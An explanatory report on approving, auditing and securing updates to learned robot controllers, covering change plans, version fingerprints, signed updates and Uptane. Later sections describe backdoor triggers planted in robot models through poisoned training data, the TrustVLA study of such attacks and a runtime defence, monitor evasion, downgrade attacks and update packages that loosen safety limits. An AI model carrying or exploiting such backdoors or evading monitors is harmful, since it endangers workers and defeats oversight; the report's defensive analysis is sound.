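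Compliance is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects to measure the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, but a retesting rule works only if somebody notices that the weapon or its surroundings have changed.

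| Rule | What it mainly limits | When a change needs fresh approval | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Performance and procedure | Usually when the change is significant and outside the plan | In use, optional |
| EU AI Act | Purpose and compliance with its requirements | When it is unplanned and affects either one | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
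| EU Machinery Regulation | Task and movement space | When it is unplanned, raises risk and calls for added protection | Applies from January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Procedure | When it affects what the authority approved | In force, but not in the United States |
| EU aviation guidance | Learning in service, which it leaves out | Retraining counts as a design change | Guidance for applicants |
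| US Directive 3000.09 | Purpose and procedure | When algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially | In force, update ordered |

### The case for freezing

People who want a controller to stay frozen between approvals argue that safety evidence describes only the version that was tested, that any change may make this evidence worthless, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes will. They also consider retesting affordable. They conclude that makers should keep the approved version fixed, and retest and resubmit the whole controller whenever they want to change it.

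The first premise is true of test results, since a success rate from 300 attempts describes only the weights that made those attempts. It is less true of proofs, because the theorem behind a safety filter holds for any controller, and a certified region covers every set of weights inside it.

Much of the evidence on regressions supports the second premise, since both Waymo's school-bus fault and the forgetting example involved behaviour that nobody meant to change. But the premise that any change may have such effects applies to unrestricted changes. If an update can change only a bounded correction, the worst case is smaller and the maker can sometimes calculate it, so the maker can still use some of what it knew before the update.

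The third premise is true for only some machines. At three minutes an attempt, 300 attempts on a warehouse arm take 15 hours, which is short enough to repeat for every monthly release. A driverless car that averages one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles would have to drive 3.6 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that a new version's rate is no higher. Twenty test cars driving 1,000 miles a week each would take 180 weeks. Simulation can replace some of that driving, but only for faults that the simulator reproduces.

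The argument also assumes that a frozen controller stays as good as it was, though its supporters seldom say so. Freezing fixes the weights, but grippers, parcels and security threats still change, so a frozen machine also needs retesting, though less often. The argument is strongest where retesting is cheap, surroundings change slowly and one failure can kill many people, conditions that fit an airliner better than a parcel-handling arm.

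### The case for approving changes in advance

The FDA allows change plans so that AI-enabled devices can improve repeatedly while the agency keeps a reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Its officials describe the plans as a way for makers to carry out significant changes they already intend. On this view, a regulator who has examined the method, limits and tests learns little more from reading the same application every six months.

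Such a plan only covers updates the maker can foresee. A maker can reasonably expect to need updates for new sensors, worn grippers and new parcel types, but defects are much harder to predict. Waymo could have planned for regular retraining, but it's hard to imagine a plan written in 2024 that listed a repair for cars treating a waiting school bus as a vehicle they were blocking. Unplanned repairs must still go through the ordinary approval process, so a plan helps most with updates that aren't urgent.

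Approving an update plan in advance also assumes that the plan's tests would catch a bad update. Small losses can add up over many updates that all comply with the plan, unless it requires comparing each update with the original release, sharing one allowance for error across all future updates, and using fresh test data each time. These terms are easy to agree on at the start, but a maker has no reason to volunteer them later.

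The remaining assumption is that makers follow the plan. A regulator can check this only from records, some time after the update. Limits that the machine enforces, such as a cap on a correction or a clamp on the weights, require less trust than a promise to run certain tests. Tests are still needed to show that a new version grips well, but they can't cover every state the arm may reach, so a plan that combines limits and tests is better than one with either alone.

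### The case for rapid patching

Supporters of fast updates object that both approaches ignore the harm done by waiting. The Pentagon took their view in its memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Each approval step gets a responsible owner and a deadline, and reviewers should finish legal reviews of weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Approvers issue interim permission when testing points to low or manageable risk. Delay immediately harms a base under drone attack, and the enemy can change its drones faster than an office can review a defence against them.

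The civilian version of the argument is about known defects. Every machine in service keeps the fault until the maker finishes testing a repair. The fault is almost certain to cause harm in that time, but a regression only might. Security holes are the clearest case, because attackers may learn of them while the maker is testing the patch.

The memorandum also bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids much duplicated work for conventional software. For a learned controller the condition is circular, because the purpose of the review is to find out whether retraining created a new risk. Somebody has to decide beforehand which changes count as material, which again requires a list of pre-authorised changes.

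Fast patching leaves users to find faults that testing would have found, so it depends on good monitoring and quick rollback. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's instruction on software development, in effect since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, a check that a hurried team might skip. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. The rule is about AI that writes code, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a robot that adjusts its own weights.

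### One week, eight weeks, or restricted operation

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose a defect in a fleet of arms causes 0.5 incidents a week. The maker could release a repair after one week, with a 10% chance that it introduces a regression, or after eight weeks of testing, with a 2% chance. Let *R* be the number of incidents that a regression would cause before the maker removed it. The expected number of incidents is

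one week: 0.5 × 1 + 0.10*R*

eight weeks: 0.5 × 8 + 0.02*R*

Waiting leads to 3.5 extra incidents but lowers the risk of a regression by 8 percentage points. If a regression would cause *R* incidents, the two choices are equal when 0.08*R* = 3.5, so *R* is about 44. The fast repair is better if *R* is smaller than that.

A regression that caused two incidents a week would have to go unnoticed for 22 weeks to cause 44 incidents, so a maker with good monitoring should usually patch quickly. But incidents are not always equally serious. If the defect dents parcels and a regression could crush a worker's hand, one such injury may matter more than 44 dented parcels, and the maker should wait.

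The threshold also depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. If the fast repair had a 20% chance of a regression, the threshold would fall to about 19 incidents, and with a 5% chance it would rise to about 117. If attackers learned of a security hole and the defect's rate rose from 0.5 to 5 incidents a week, the threshold would rise to about 440. A hurried repair may also fail to fix the defect, as the school-bus incidents after Waymo's hotfix suggest. If the fast repair had a 50% chance of doing nothing until the tested one arrived in week eight, it would lose half its advantage and the threshold would fall to about 22.

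A third choice is to restrict operation at once and test the repair for the full eight weeks. If the defect affects only plastic-wrapped parcels, people can handle those instead of the arms. The table is based on the assumption that a restriction prevents 80% of the incidents and adds no new risk.

| Incidents a regression would cause | Repair after one week | Repair after eight weeks | Restrict now, repair after eight weeks |
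|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 44 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

Restriction gives the fewest incidents in every row, but it has to be reasonably effective. In the first row, the fast repair would lead to fewer incidents if restriction prevented less than about two-thirds of them. Restriction also adds manual work. If a fifth of the 2,000 parcels that an arm lifts each day are wrapped in plastic, people would have to lift 22,400 parcels per arm over the eight weeks. Waymo accepted a similar trade-off when it took its cars off freeways until it had a remedy for the closed lanes.

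A restriction can shift risk elsewhere as well as remove it. Cars kept off freeways drive more miles on city streets, and workers who lift parcels in place of a machine can hurt their backs. Still, a change that only narrows what a machine does needs much less new evidence than a repair to the controller, because the machine mostly stays in conditions that earlier tests covered. A maker could include such restrictions in its change plan from the start, with the signs that would trigger each one. It could then impose a restriction the day its trigger appears and submit the repair for approval while the arms keep working on cardboard.

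## What an audit can establish after an update

Approval rules protect people only if somebody can check afterwards what the maker did. Suppose the warehouse arm crushes a box the day after an update. An auditor would want to know which version was running, what had changed since the approval, whether the change caused the damage, and whether the approval still covers the arm. Answering each question takes different records, and a maker can have excellent records for one and none for another.

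| Question | Records that help to answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Fingerprints of the weights, prompts, settings and guard, with times | Whether the machine really ran the recorded files |
| What changed since the approval? | Both versions, training data and settings, the code that ran | How much the change matters in use |
| Did the change cause the event? | Sensor logs, guard interventions, both versions in working order | Conditions that no sensor recorded |
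| Does the approval still hold? | Terms of the approval, all test results, current loads and uses | Risks that the approval never considered |

### Which version was running

An engineer can identify a file by its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Every identical copy of a file has the same hash, but changing even one weight produces a completely different one. If the hash of the weights in the arm matches that of the approved release, the weights are the same.

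The weights are only part of the controller. To compare two learning procedures fairly, Han and colleagues start both from the same policy, memory and normalisation statistics, which convert between a model's internal scale and physical units. If the grasping skill outputs 0.5 and the stored scale is 20 newtons, the gripper applies 10 newtons. If the stored scale is 38 newtons, the same output makes it apply 19 newtons, although the fingerprint of the weights is the same. A version record therefore also needs fingerprints of the scales, prompts, memory, maps and guard settings, and the time each took effect.

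Identifying a controller's version is harder when it learns on the machine. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fingerprint of the weights no longer matches after the first update in the field. That is true of a fingerprint taken at the factory, but the arm can also save copies of its weights as it learns. If learning changes a million numbers of 4 bytes each, a copy takes 4 MB, and hourly copies for a year take about 35 GB. An auditor could then identify the version to within an hour.

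Testing the arm's behaviour is a poor substitute for such copies. Qin and colleagues gave a 24-question test to two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the models gave identical answers to every question. The test would not have revealed the change if a supplier had swapped one for the other. A longer test might distinguish these two models, but any fixed test detects only the differences its questions bring out.

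The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to keep this information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Read strictly, this would require a robot arm that learns overnight to log its own training.

### One fingerprint for many versions

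The usual tools for staged releases give a system a new fingerprint whenever its software changes. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, consider this a problem for robots, because certificates, insurance records and logs all refer to the fingerprint. If it changes during every trial of a new version, the safest practice is to certify the robot again each time, which they call prohibitive. They therefore designed a fingerprint that an update to a skill can't change:

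identity = *H*(prompt ‖ environment policy ‖ runtime policy ‖ capability names ‖ persona ‖ runtime version)

*H* is SHA-256, a standard fingerprint formula, and ‖ joins the items together. The runtime is the software between the planner and the robot, the persona is a profile that the operator assigns, and a capability is a module such as a grasping skill. The formula includes the capabilities' names but not their version numbers, so an arm with the skills "grasp" and "place" keeps its fingerprint when "grasp" goes from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. Adding a skill, or editing the persona or a policy file, changes the fingerprint.

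During an update, the software checks the new version against its rules and runs it silently. It then puts the version into provisional service for 30 seconds. If the measurements are good, a single step makes the new version permanent. Otherwise the old one stays.

The proof that the fingerprint stays constant goes step by step. An update consists of at most seven kinds of step, and each writes only to the lists of versions, the log or the record of the update's progress. None of these is an input to *H*, and *H* always gives the same output for the same inputs. So no step changes the fingerprint, and it keeps its original value after any number of steps.

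The researchers also had a program check every reachable state in a simplified model of the process, with two capability names and three versions. All 38 states had the same fingerprint. Another program scanned the code for instructions that write to any of the six inputs, and 10,000 random workloads produced no change either. Finally, they ran 100 update cycles on a simulated Franka Panda arm, and all 400 logged transitions had one fingerprint. When they added the version numbers to the fingerprint formula, every cycle produced three fingerprints, one each before, during and after the trial.

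These results follow from the choice of inputs. Qin and colleagues concede that confirming a tautology several times leaves it a tautology. They argue, however, that the property is a real constraint because a small change to the formula breaks it. That is a fair defence of the checks as tests of the update software, but they provide no evidence about the new skill. Each simulated trial included only five grasp requests, and even five successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. One of the software's tests requires it to make a new version permanent when that version received no work during its trial.

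A test of software crashes is useful to a robot's owner. The researchers made the monitoring code fail partway through each of 50 updates, and the software returned to the old version every time. Without the recovery code, the provisional version stayed active in all 50 runs, even though the system had marked the update as finished.

### Does one certificate cover every version?

Qin and colleagues conclude that a system which a certifier has approved once can ship new versions of its skills under the same certificate, as long as the names and the other inputs stay the same. The argument has three premises:

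1. An update to a skill leaves the fingerprint unchanged.
2. A system with an unchanged fingerprint is still the system that the certifier approved.
3. A certificate remains valid for as long as the system is the one that the certifier approved.

Suppose the certifier tests version 1.0.0 of the warehouse arm's grasping skill, which holds a 1 kg cardboard box with 10 newtons. Version 1.1.0 holds everything with 19 newtons and crushes cardboard boxes. The interface contract allows 5 to 20 newtons, so the contract check accepts the new version. Both versions are named "grasp", so the update does not change the arm's fingerprint.

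The proof shows that the fingerprint is unchanged, and it is reasonable for a certificate to last as long as the approved system does. The argument is weak where it assumes that an unchanged fingerprint means an unchanged system. If the certifier relied on 300 test grasps, version 1.0.0 made all of them, so the updated arm that crushes boxes is not the system that passed. If the certifier approved only the names, the policies and the contract, the arm is still the approved system, but the certificate never covered whether boxes stay intact.

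The researchers recognise this limitation. They write that a new grasping version with stronger torque can be "invisible to identity yet real to physics", and they rely on the rule checks and contracts to constrain behaviour. A certifier could make the claim sound by approving tighter limits, such as 9 to 11 newtons for a 1 kg cardboard box, and requiring the arm to enforce them. Every version within those limits would then meet the terms of the certificate. But the limits would protect the boxes equally well if the fingerprint changed with every update.

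The fingerprint can also change when behaviour doesn't. Renaming "grasp" to "pick" or correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes the arm's fingerprint but not its weights. An unchanged fingerprint shows that the prompt and policy files are the same as before, so if the guard's limits are in those files, an auditor doesn't have to compare them again.

Defenders of the design can point out that the log records each change of version, and that a maker who adds or renames a capability gets a new identity anyway. The log can show which version crushed the box, but the auditor is then relying on the log instead of the fingerprint, and every entry has to include the version. Qin and colleagues count it as an advantage that all entries from an update cycle carry the same fingerprint, but entries with only that fingerprint would not help someone investigating a crushed box.

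The rule about names gives weaker protection. A maker has no reason to rename a skill that got worse, and a skill called "grasp" could learn to throw parcels and keep its name. *Governable Individuals*, a later proposal from some of the same researchers, reports a software test with 32 disguised forbidden actions. A monitor that judged actions by name allowed 75% of them, while one that traced what each action touched allowed none. The proposal also requires the operator's signature and a new fingerprint when a robot's model comes from a new supplier.

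A robot's learned memory can stay outside the fingerprint too. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) describes such a robot as "operationally changed and identity-unchanged", and presents this as an advantage for audits. The better safeguard in that design is a fixed rule that computes the memory from a log of past events. An auditor with the log can rerun the rule to recover what was in the planner's memory on the day of an incident.

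### A new identity with every update

Uptane, a system for updating car software, instead changes the identity with every update. The two grasping versions would then have different fingerprints, so anyone could see that the tests of 1.0.0 don't cover 1.1.0.

Qin and colleagues object that in a fleet of a million vehicles that each update once a week, a million identities change every week. Each change has to reach the certifier, the insurer, the regulator and the fleet's own records, and rechecking a certificate typically takes hours to days. They accept the design for cars, whose computers update infrequently, but not for robots that retrain often.

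The figure of a million is too high if all the vehicles receive the same release, because they then share one new software fingerprint and the regulator records one new entry. The objection is stronger for arms that learn individually, because each has its own weights. Even so, a maker could use one constant label to identify the machine and its approved limits, and a second label that changes with the exact software. A timestamped log would link the two. A new software label would not by itself require a new certificate, since the approval rules would decide that, and an auditor could still tell the two grasping versions apart.

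### From the live version to the cause

Knowing which version was live when behaviour changed doesn't show that the version caused the change. For example, Tesla used to ask regulators to redact parts of its robotaxi crash reports as confidential, but the unredacted reports suggest that remote operators were driving in at least two crashes in Austin, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025 an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. An auditor who only matched the crash dates with software releases might have wrongly blamed an update.

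Causes can also combine. Suppose an update raises the arm's grip on cardboard from 10 to 13 newtons, and in the same week the warehouse switches to thinner boxes. The share of crushed boxes rises from 1% to 10%. An engineer who has kept the old skill and some of the old boxes can run 200 lifts with each of the four combinations of skill and box.

| | Old boxes crushed | Thin boxes crushed |
|---|---|---|
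| Old skill, 10 newtons | 2 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| New skill, 13 newtons | 2 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

On thin boxes, the update caused about 16 of the 20 losses. It did no harm on old boxes, so an accurate release test on old boxes would still have missed the problem. An auditor couldn't have separated the effect of the update from that of the boxes using only the records of the two weeks.

A swap like this works only if everything else stays the same, including the planner, the guard and the gripper pads. Qin and colleagues met this condition only partly in the peg-in-hole study. They changed just the handover rule, but they couldn't start the simulator from the same positions under both rules, so they had no matched pairs of attempts. If the rule made no difference, all four training runs would move in the same direction by chance 12.5% of the time, so the size of the improvement is stronger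 evidence than its consistency across runs.

After an accident, an auditor can replay the sensor log through both versions. If the old version would have applied 10 newtons at that moment and the new one applied 13, the update changed the command. The comparison is reliable only until the commands first differ. After that, the old version would have received different sensor readings, which a simulator has to supply. Some controllers start each movement from random numbers, so the log has to include those, or the replay may give a different command each time.

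The guard has to be on during the replay because, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains, a safety monitor's intervention can alter or remove an accident sequence. With the guard off, a simulated arm might hit a wall that the real guard would have kept it away from. The paper also classifies each of the monitor's decisions as right or wrong, depending on whether going ahead would have broken a predefined safety condition. An auditor can count wrong decisions this way, but a log that lists only interventions omits the cases where the guard should have acted and didn't, so the auditor also needs sensor data from ordinary operation.

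**Lost records.** When Qin and colleagues compared their own system with its documentation, they found several gaps that would have stopped an outside auditor:

- They had not preserved the weights of two trained controllers from the guard experiment, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly.
- The documentation described random shifts of up to 5 cm in the objects' positions, but the code never applied them.
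- The released training code fails on first use with the listed software versions, so the code that produced the results must have been different.

These researchers were checking their own work and had full access to it. An auditor who wants to know what an update changed should therefore ask for the code and settings that actually ran, and check the release notes against them.

### Whether the approval still holds

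An approval can lapse even if the software version is unchanged, for instance when an owner permits loads too heavy for the guard's braking rate. A fingerprint of the software would not detect this. Conversely, a completely retrained skill may keep its approval if the retraining followed a change plan. The auditor therefore has to compare both the software and the machine's current use with the terms of the approval.

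A pass is weaker evidence after repeated tests on the same data, so the auditor should see the failed tests and know how many versions the maker tried.

### Who can run the checks

The maker of a driverless fleet usually owns the cars, the logs and all the old versions of the controller. An outside auditor has to get access to these records and check whether they are genuine.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for software agents, uses a common protection against altered logs. Each entry includes a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

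*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *n* ‖ entryₙ)

If somebody changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. But the log's owner could quickly recompute all the later fingerprints, and the altered log would look intact. If the warehouse sends the latest fingerprint to its insurer every night, the insurer can detect any later change to the entries it covers. The method also lets the owner erase old content, such as video of workers, without breaking the chain. It can't show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it.

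Rules on data access are newer. In June 2026, UN vehicle regulators adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform (UN News, 2026). Each vehicle must also have a recorder whose safety data are available for oversight. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft of a companion regulation required manufacturers to let people retrieve these data in standard formats through an electronic interface and to explain how to interpret them. Under that requirement, an outsider could read the data without relying entirely on the manufacturer's analysis.

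The recorder captures limited data. An April 2026 correction to the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At 65 mph a car covers about 200 metres in seven seconds, so the images might not show the first warning signs of a closed lane. When a car passes a school bus without touching anything, the recorder would save images only if the list of triggering events includes such a case.

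Suppliers think the rules may require too much. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-part makers, warns that excessive data retention would raise storage costs. That objection is weak against storing 14 seconds of images around a rare event, though stronger against storing everything. The meaning of "readily accessible" was still unsettled in May, when the working group was planning guidance on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

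The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robot arms, requires machines to be able to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record the safety decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep those data for one year. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. These provisions give insurers and injured workers no access, and a grasping skill behind a conventional speed cap might not count as safety software. A warehouse that wants such records should ask for them in the purchase contract. It can also rehearse an audit by choosing a past day and trying to work out which versions ran. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot systems, includes tests of this kind of reconstruction.

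Recorded data show what a machine did, but testing whether an update caused it requires working copies of both versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes wider access for auditors of the leading AI companies, including enough computing power to rerun evaluations and tools to inspect logs and records of how each model was made. Auditors would draw adverse inferences if a company refused access without adequate justification, and a fair process would settle disputes. If the same rule applied to robots, a maker that couldn't produce the old grasping skill would risk a finding that the update caused the damage. This would give makers a strong reason to keep old versions, though it would be harsh on a small company that lost a file by accident.

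An auditor doesn't need to take away a maker's weights, which the maker will want to protect as trade secrets. On release day, the maker could give the auditor only the fingerprint of each version. After an incident, the maker would run both versions on parcels the auditor chooses, and the auditor would check that the files match the fingerprints. A dishonest maker could still register one file and install another. To rule that out, a secure chip in the arm would have to measure the software as it starts and sign the result. Qin and colleagues likewise conclude that when a supplier might adapt to behavioural tests, the proof has to come from cryptography or hardware.

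## Who may send an update, and who may change the limits

An auditor can check that a machine's software matches its fingerprint and still not know whether the right people installed it. Anyone who can send the warehouse arm new software can change how it moves, so attackers have good reason to target the update path. The maker has to protect that path and decide who may change the guard, the tests and the other limits on updates.

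### Signed updates

To sign an update, a maker computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key, a secret that never leaves the maker. Each arm holds only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so a thief who takes an arm apart still cannot forge an update. If anyone alters even one weight in transit, verification fails and the arm keeps its old software.

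Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, relied on encryption instead. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software weaknesses, outsiders could obtain the key material that protected the company's update files, then alter an update that the robot would still accept. The weakness appeared to affect every model on sale on 26 February 2026. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the original disclosure by a group of security researchers, suggests adding signatures to fix it. The group did not notify Unitree, citing past hostility to such reports, and its disclosure lists no fix from the company. The immediate danger was limited because nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update into a robot without its owner's knowledge.

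Signing updates makes their security depend on keeping the private key secret. If the maker signs every update with one key, anyone who steals it can update every machine the maker has sold.

### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane, a design for updating car software, spreads this risk over several keys. Four roles, each held by a person or a program, sign different records.

| Role | What it signs | What this helps to prevent |
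|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | Use of a stolen key after the maker has revoked it |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each software file | Installation of files the maker never released |
| Snapshot | The versions of the Targets records released together | Combinations of genuine files that don't work together |
| Timestamp | A dated notice of the latest Snapshot | Endless repetition of an old update while a repair exists |

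The Timestamp check needs a trustworthy clock in the car. Uptane's guidance advises against taking the time from GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

Uptane also requires two separate servers, called repositories, each with its own set of roles. The Image repository stores the software files, is controlled by people, and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automated and uses a database of each vehicle's parts to decide which files that vehicle should install. It signs new instructions at every request, so its signing keys have to be online, where a thief can reach them more easily.

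In Uptane, the car's main computer installs a file only if the Director and Image repositories have both signed the same size and hash for it. A thief with the Director's keys can therefore order only files that the Image repository also lists. If the records include compatible hardware and a release number, the thief can't order a file for the wrong part or an older version, but can still withhold repairs. A thief with the Image repository's keys can sign a malicious file, but the Director won't order it. The protection fails if one attacker controls both repositories, which Uptane assumes won't happen.

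Some small computers in a car are too slow for all these checks, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's signature. Uptane's deployment guidance warns that someone with the Director's Targets key and access to the car's internal network could make such a computer install malicious software. Such a computer also has no secure way to invalidate a stolen key. A computer that can run a learned controller easily has enough power for the full check, so a maker has no good reason to skip it.

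A maker can let a supplier sign updates to the supplier's own parts. The permission lists the files it covers and, optionally, the hardware. For example, a gripper supplier's key could then sign a new grasping skill but not a new guard.

### Old versions with valid signatures

An old version still carries the maker's valid signature after someone finds a security hole in that version. In a downgrade attack, the attacker reinstalls the old version and exploits the hole. The maker also needs to be able to reinstall old versions in order to roll back updates. In *TUF*, a discussion on the website of the update tool Mender, one contributor writes that downgrade protection conflicts with Mender's ability to roll back, which the contributor calls important for robustness.

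A counter is the usual way to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old, insecure release. Each release carries a number, and the machine rejects any release whose number is lower than the one it has stored. Suppose version 7 of the arm's software has a security hole, version 8 fixes it, and version 9 drops too many parcels. The maker wants to go back to version 8 without letting an attacker reinstall version 7. If the counter rises with every version, the arm also rejects version 8. The maker can solve this by re-signing version 8's files with the number 10, which takes time and needs the signing keys.

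The maker could instead raise the counter only when it closes a security hole, so that version 7 carries the number 3 and versions 8 and 9 both carry 4. The arm could then go back to 8 immediately but would still reject 7. But Uptane's guidance in *Exceptional operations* advises against letting versions share a number, because an attacker who controls the Director could then install the obsolete one. This matters for a learned controller even without a security hole, because if version 9 had corrected a grip that crushed hands, the attacker could bring that grip back by ordering version 8. A maker that lets versions share a number should raise it whenever an update fixes a dangerous fault, whether or not the fault concerns security.

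If the arm raises its stored counter as soon as a new version starts its trial, it can't return to the old version if the trial fails. If it waits until the trial ends, an attacker can bring back the old version during the trial, so trials of security patches should be short.

Tesla's Wall Connector, a charger for electric cars, had no protection against downgrades, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Wall Connector Firmware Downgrade Vulnerability* (2025). An attacker standing next to the charger could combine this with other weaknesses to run arbitrary code. In version 24.44.3, Tesla added a counter to block older versions. Synacktiv's *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector* reports that only the installer checked the counter, not the start-up software, so an old signed version could still return. Tesla has since fixed that too. A robot arm needs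 to check its counter every time it starts, as well as when it installs an update.

### Why a valid signature does not make a module sound

Uptane's scope excludes malicious software inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the package. In a learned module, the malicious behavior may come from training rather than code. An attacker who can add examples to the training data, or who publishes a ready-made model for others to fine-tune, can create a module that works normally until a particular pattern appears in the camera image. The maker may then sign the module without knowing it has been compromised.

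Suppose the grasping skill has a third weight and sets the grip to *w*₁ × mass + *w*₂ × slipperiness + *w*₃ × sticker, where the last input is 1 if a certain sticker is on the parcel and 0 otherwise. With *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₃ = −10, a 1 kg cardboard box gets the right grip of 10 newtons, but the same box with the sticker gets none. A release gate that tests 300 boxes without stickers will miss this fault, and the attacker can choose when to trigger it by putting the sticker on a parcel.

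Fine-tuning on the warehouse's own parcels doesn't help either. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the sticker input is 0 for every parcel, so *w*₃ stays at −10.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, studied this problem in real robot models. They reproduced two published attacks on OpenVLA, an open model that steers robot arms, and tested the poisoned models on four sets of simulated tasks. The models succeeded in 92.6% to 98.6% of attempts without the trigger, depending on the attack and the tasks, but always failed when the trigger was in view. One of the two attacks had still worked after further fine-tuning on clean data.

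Their defence works while the robot runs and does not change the model's weights. It measures how the model's internal uncertainty varies across the parts of the image and from layer to layer, and combines the measurements into a score *R*. It uses runs without a trigger to set a threshold τ. When *R* exceeds τ, it looks for a small region, at most about 6% of the image, that brings *R* back below τ when covered. It then fills that region in to match its surroundings and gives the model the repaired image. If it finds no such region, it switches to a fail-safe response.

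The defence detected the trigger in all but 11 of 4,000 simulated runs and raised no false alarm in 4,000 runs without the trigger. The success rate with the trigger present rose from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%. Compressing the images or adding noise to them did not help. A method that repairs the weights hardly helped against one attack and gave success rates from 1% to 77% against the other. Some doubt remains about false alarms, since the 4,000 clean runs are also consistent with a rate of 0.075%, or 1.5 false alarms a day on an arm that lifts 2,000 parcels a day.

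On a real arm, Fu and colleagues gave a different poisoned model, π₀.₅, 30 attempts at each of two tasks.

| Real-arm test | Strawberries into a bowl | Blocks onto a plate, then stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Poisoned model, no trigger | 17 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Poisoned model, trigger in view | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Poisoned model, trigger in view, with the defence | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

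The defence restored most of the performance lost to the trigger. It could not restore the performance lost to the poisoning itself on the strawberry task, where the poisoned model did clearly worse than the clean one even without a trigger. A release gate that used ordinary tests to compare the two models on that task might have stopped the poisoned one.

Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that occupy a small part of the image. The repair may fail if the trigger tints the whole picture or is inseparable from the object the robot has to handle, or if an attacker designs the trigger to evade the monitor. The user must also be able to read the model's internal activity, which the supplier of a closed model may not allow. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related defence that looks for image regions receiving abnormal attention and reconstructs the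 image without them. Its good results are not independent confirmation, because the two teams share several members.

The threshold τ comes from runs of one particular model, so each update to the weights requires a new calibration. A dishonest module supplier who also supplies the calibration can set τ so high that the alarm never sounds.

### What the limits still contain

Suppose the poisoned grasping skill passes every check and is then used on a box with the sticker. The speed cap still applies. If the arm also enforces the contract's minimum grip of 5 newtons during a lift, it raises the skill's command from zero to 5. The box still falls, because it needs at least 9. A guard limits what a malicious update can do, but the update can still do a lot of harm within those limits.

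A sandbox limits what the skill can reach, but it doesn't block the trigger, which arrives through the camera the skill needs.

Limits on weights vary more in how well they protect. A certified region for cardboard boxes, calculated from boxes without stickers, restricts *w*₁ but leaves *w*₃ free, because *w*₃ has no effect on those boxes. A simple limit on the size of each change works better here. If an update may move each weight by at most 1 from the approved version, *w*₃ can fall from 0 only to −1, and the box with the sticker gets 9 newtons, which is just enough. But ten updates could take *w*₃ to −10 unless the maker measures the change from the original release. The same limit would stop *w*₂ from rising to the 6 that plastic-wrapped parcels need. No limit on updates helps if the first approved model was already poisoned.

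All of these protections assume that the update can't change the limits. Suppose an update package contains the new skill and a settings file that raises the speed cap from 0.5 to 5 metres a second. The signature is valid, and the guard's code is unchanged and works as designed, but the arm can now move ten times as fast, with a hundred times the kinetic energy. The same package could widen the weight region, give the sandbox a network connection, loosen the release tests for the next update or reset the stored version counter to zero.

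Yarbo's robot lawnmowers also had this type of fault. According to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*, thousands of them shared one administrator password, and the security researcher Andreas Makris, who also found the Unitree weakness, took control of a 200-pound mower from about 6,000 miles away. Owners could change the password, but regular updates reportedly reset it to the shared one. Yarbo has since closed its remote diagnostic connections, given each machine its own credentials and promised to log access. But it kept a way to access the machines itself, and Makris was not convinced by the fix.

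### Separate permissions

The remedy is to give the candidate, its tests, the guard and the installer separate permissions, so that nobody who controls one of them can change the others. On the warehouse arm, the division might look like this:

| Part | Who may change it | What their key must not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping skill | Developers | Editing the tests or the guard |
| Release tests and thresholds | Test team | Editing the skill under test |
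| Guard, its settings and the sandbox's permissions | Safety engineers | Signing a new skill |
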